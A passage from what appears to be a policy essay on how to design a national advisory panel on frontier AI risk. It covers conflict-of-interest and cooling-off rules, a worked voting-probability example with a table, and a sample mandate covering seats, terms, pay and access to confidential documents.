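An auditor examines one company, so a ban on owning shares in that company is enough. Because a panel advises on all frontier developers and its advice could move the value of any of them, a ban for its members would have to cover them all. Extending the ban to ordinary index funds, which hold small stakes in hundreds of companies, would be unreasonable. Brundage and colleagues distinguish between direct and indirect holdings but leave the detailed rules for later.

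Former staff are a harder case. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier developers are still private companies, so people who have left may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. Excluding them completely would deprive a panel of some of the most useful candidates. It would be better to let them help as specialists, with their shares disclosed, and to give them a vote only after they have sold. Placing the shares in a trust would not remove the conflict of interest, because the owner would still know what they were and profit if their value rose.

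A cooling-off period before a person joins a panel weakens loyalty to a former employer. Another can apply after the person leaves, so that members don't go easy on a company in the hope of a job. Charnock and colleagues list cooling-off periods among the ways to protect a company's intellectual property. A government that copied a clause from an evaluator's contract might therefore protect that property rather than the independence of the panel's advice.

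A long wait before joining also leaves members with outdated knowledge, because frontier AI changes quickly. Somebody who left a developer two years ago will never have worked on its current models. If a long wait would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues suggest using recent employees as subcontractors with a narrow technical task instead of as lead auditors. A panel could similarly give them temporary, non-voting places in a subgroup. A ban on joining a developer after leaving the panel would probably deter younger scientists most, since they have longer careers ahead of them. A milder rule would require members to report any job talks with a developer immediately and withdraw from work that affects that developer.

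### An invented vote

Suppose a panel of 15 votes on whether to accept a company's claim that a new model is safe to release. Ten members have no ties to the company, and each has a 0.5 probability of voting to accept. If each of the other five also has a 0.5 probability of voting to accept, a majority will favour the company half the time.

If those five members instead have ties to the company, and the probability that each supports it rises to 0.8, the company gets a majority about 80% of the time. All five support it about 33% of the time, and it then needs only three of the other ten votes, which it gets in about 95% of cases. Four of the five support it about 41% of the time, and it then needs four of the other ten votes, which it gets in about 83% of cases. The 80% total also includes the cases where three or fewer of the five support it.

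| Who votes | Chance of a majority for the company |
|---|---|
| 15 members without ties | 50% |
| 14 without ties, 1 with | 56% |
| 13 without ties, 2 with | 63% |
| 12 without ties, 3 with | 69% |
| 10 without ties, 5 with | 80% |
| 10 without ties, after 5 withdraw | 38%, with a tie 25% of the time |

So a cap of three seats would leave much of the effect in place. When the five withdraw, six of the ten remaining votes make a majority. The company wins a majority about 38% of the time, its opponents win one equally often, and the panel splits five to five in the other quarter of cases. The panel therefore needs a rule for ties before its first vote. If its charter required a majority of all 15 members, as the EU's panel does for its alerts, recusal would work almost like a vote against the company, which would need eight of the ten votes and would get them only about 5% of the time.

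The calculation assumes that members vote independently, but members talk to each other. If the five persuade some of the ten, the company will do better than 80%. It may keep part of that advantage if the five join the discussion and withdraw only from the vote.

The figure of 0.8 is also deliberately high. At the FDA, members with ties only to the sponsor had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it that members without ties had. In this example, that would raise a probability of 0.5 to about 0.6, and the company would win about 60% of the time. The example measures how far the panel leans, not whether it is right. If the five favour release because they understand the model better than anyone else, their withdrawal could make the advice worse.

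### A sample mandate

The mandate below is for a national panel that advises on frontier AI risks. The last column shows which features have some evidence behind them and which are judgements.

| Feature | Terms | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Seats by expertise | 15 seats: three each for testing models, for training and safeguards, and for computer security; two each for biology and chemistry, for safety engineering, and for effects on society | Evidence, though limited, that machine learning skill does not ensure knowledge of risk. The numbers are a judgement. |
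| Search | A public call, plus direct invitations in fields with few applicants | Evidence: EFSA attracted many applicants overall but few for some panels |
| Voting core | No current employees of frontier developers, nobody with a personal contract with one, and no direct shares; recusal for lesser ties | Evidence from the FDA that some ties go with favourable votes. Applying it to AI is a judgement. |
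| Former staff | A vote one year after leaving, if they have sold their shares; temporary work without a vote before that | Judgement |
| Company staff | Answer questions and comment in writing, but leave before deliberation and drafting | Judgement |
| Subgroups | Three core members and up to four temporary specialists, who do not vote on the final advice | Evidence from EFSA and the FDA that standing bodies can use temporary specialists. No evidence that this attracts more of them. |
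| Terms | Three years, with five seats changing each year; dismissal only for breaking the rules or failing to do the work | Judgement |
| Pay | A daily fee that covers preparation and work the panel starts itself; compensation for employers | Judgement: reviewers of EFSA blamed low compensation, but did not test a higher fee |
| Confidential access | A legal power to demand documents; every voting member without a conflict may read them | Evidence that evaluators who rely on a company's cooperation can miss important data. Who should read the documents is a judgement. |
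| Dissent | The panel publishes the vote count and any minority statement | Judgement |

The seats are assigned by subject because a panel of general experts might have nobody who could assess a particular danger. There are no national or regional quotas. Ho and colleagues accept that broad representation can make a body more legitimate but harder to run as a scientific one. A national panel needs it less than the United Nations does. The appointing minister should not have a completely free choice. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the President nominate members of an American board that oversees the safety of nuclear weapons facilities. An academy could do the same for an AI panel, as long as it also considered people who are not its fellows.

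To stagger the terms, the government would draw lots at the start to give five members one-year terms, five two-year terms and five three-year terms. Each later search would cover only five seats, and ten experienced members would remain if it ran late. The disadvantage is having to run a search every year. The rule on dismissal exists because new American administrations have removed whole committees at once. A government with enough votes in parliament could still change the law.

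Members' pay is a small part of the cost of a panel like this. At a hypothetical fee of $1,000 a day for 30 days' work a year, 15 members would cost $450,000 a year. Each member's $30,000 would not tempt a senior employee of a frontier developer, but it might let a university release a young researcher from some teaching. Unlike the EU panel's fee, it also has to cover work on warnings that nobody requested.

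Letting all eligible voting members read confidential documents increases the risk of a leak. The EU's panel limits such access to three people per task, which is safer for the company but leaves most voting members relying on a colleague's summary. For a panel with 15 members and a secure reading room, wider access seems worth the risk. A developer could still ask the panel to restrict particular technical details to a subgroup, giving its reasons in writing.

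Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that staff on a government AI project be able to object anonymously through a representative. Panel members need this less because the developer doesn't employ them. But some will depend on a developer for access or computing, so dissenting members should be free to publish their reasons anonymously.

Suppose a developer tells the government that its new model cannot help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. The panel forms a subgroup of two security specialists, an expert in testing models, and a temporary member who has defended electricity networks. The subgroup demands the developer's test results and questions its engineers, who then leave. An evaluator repeats the most important test, and the subgroup sends its draft to the full panel. One professor who has a grant from the developer withdraws, leaving 14 members to vote. If the vote is tied, the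 panel publishes both sides' reasons and makes no recommendation.
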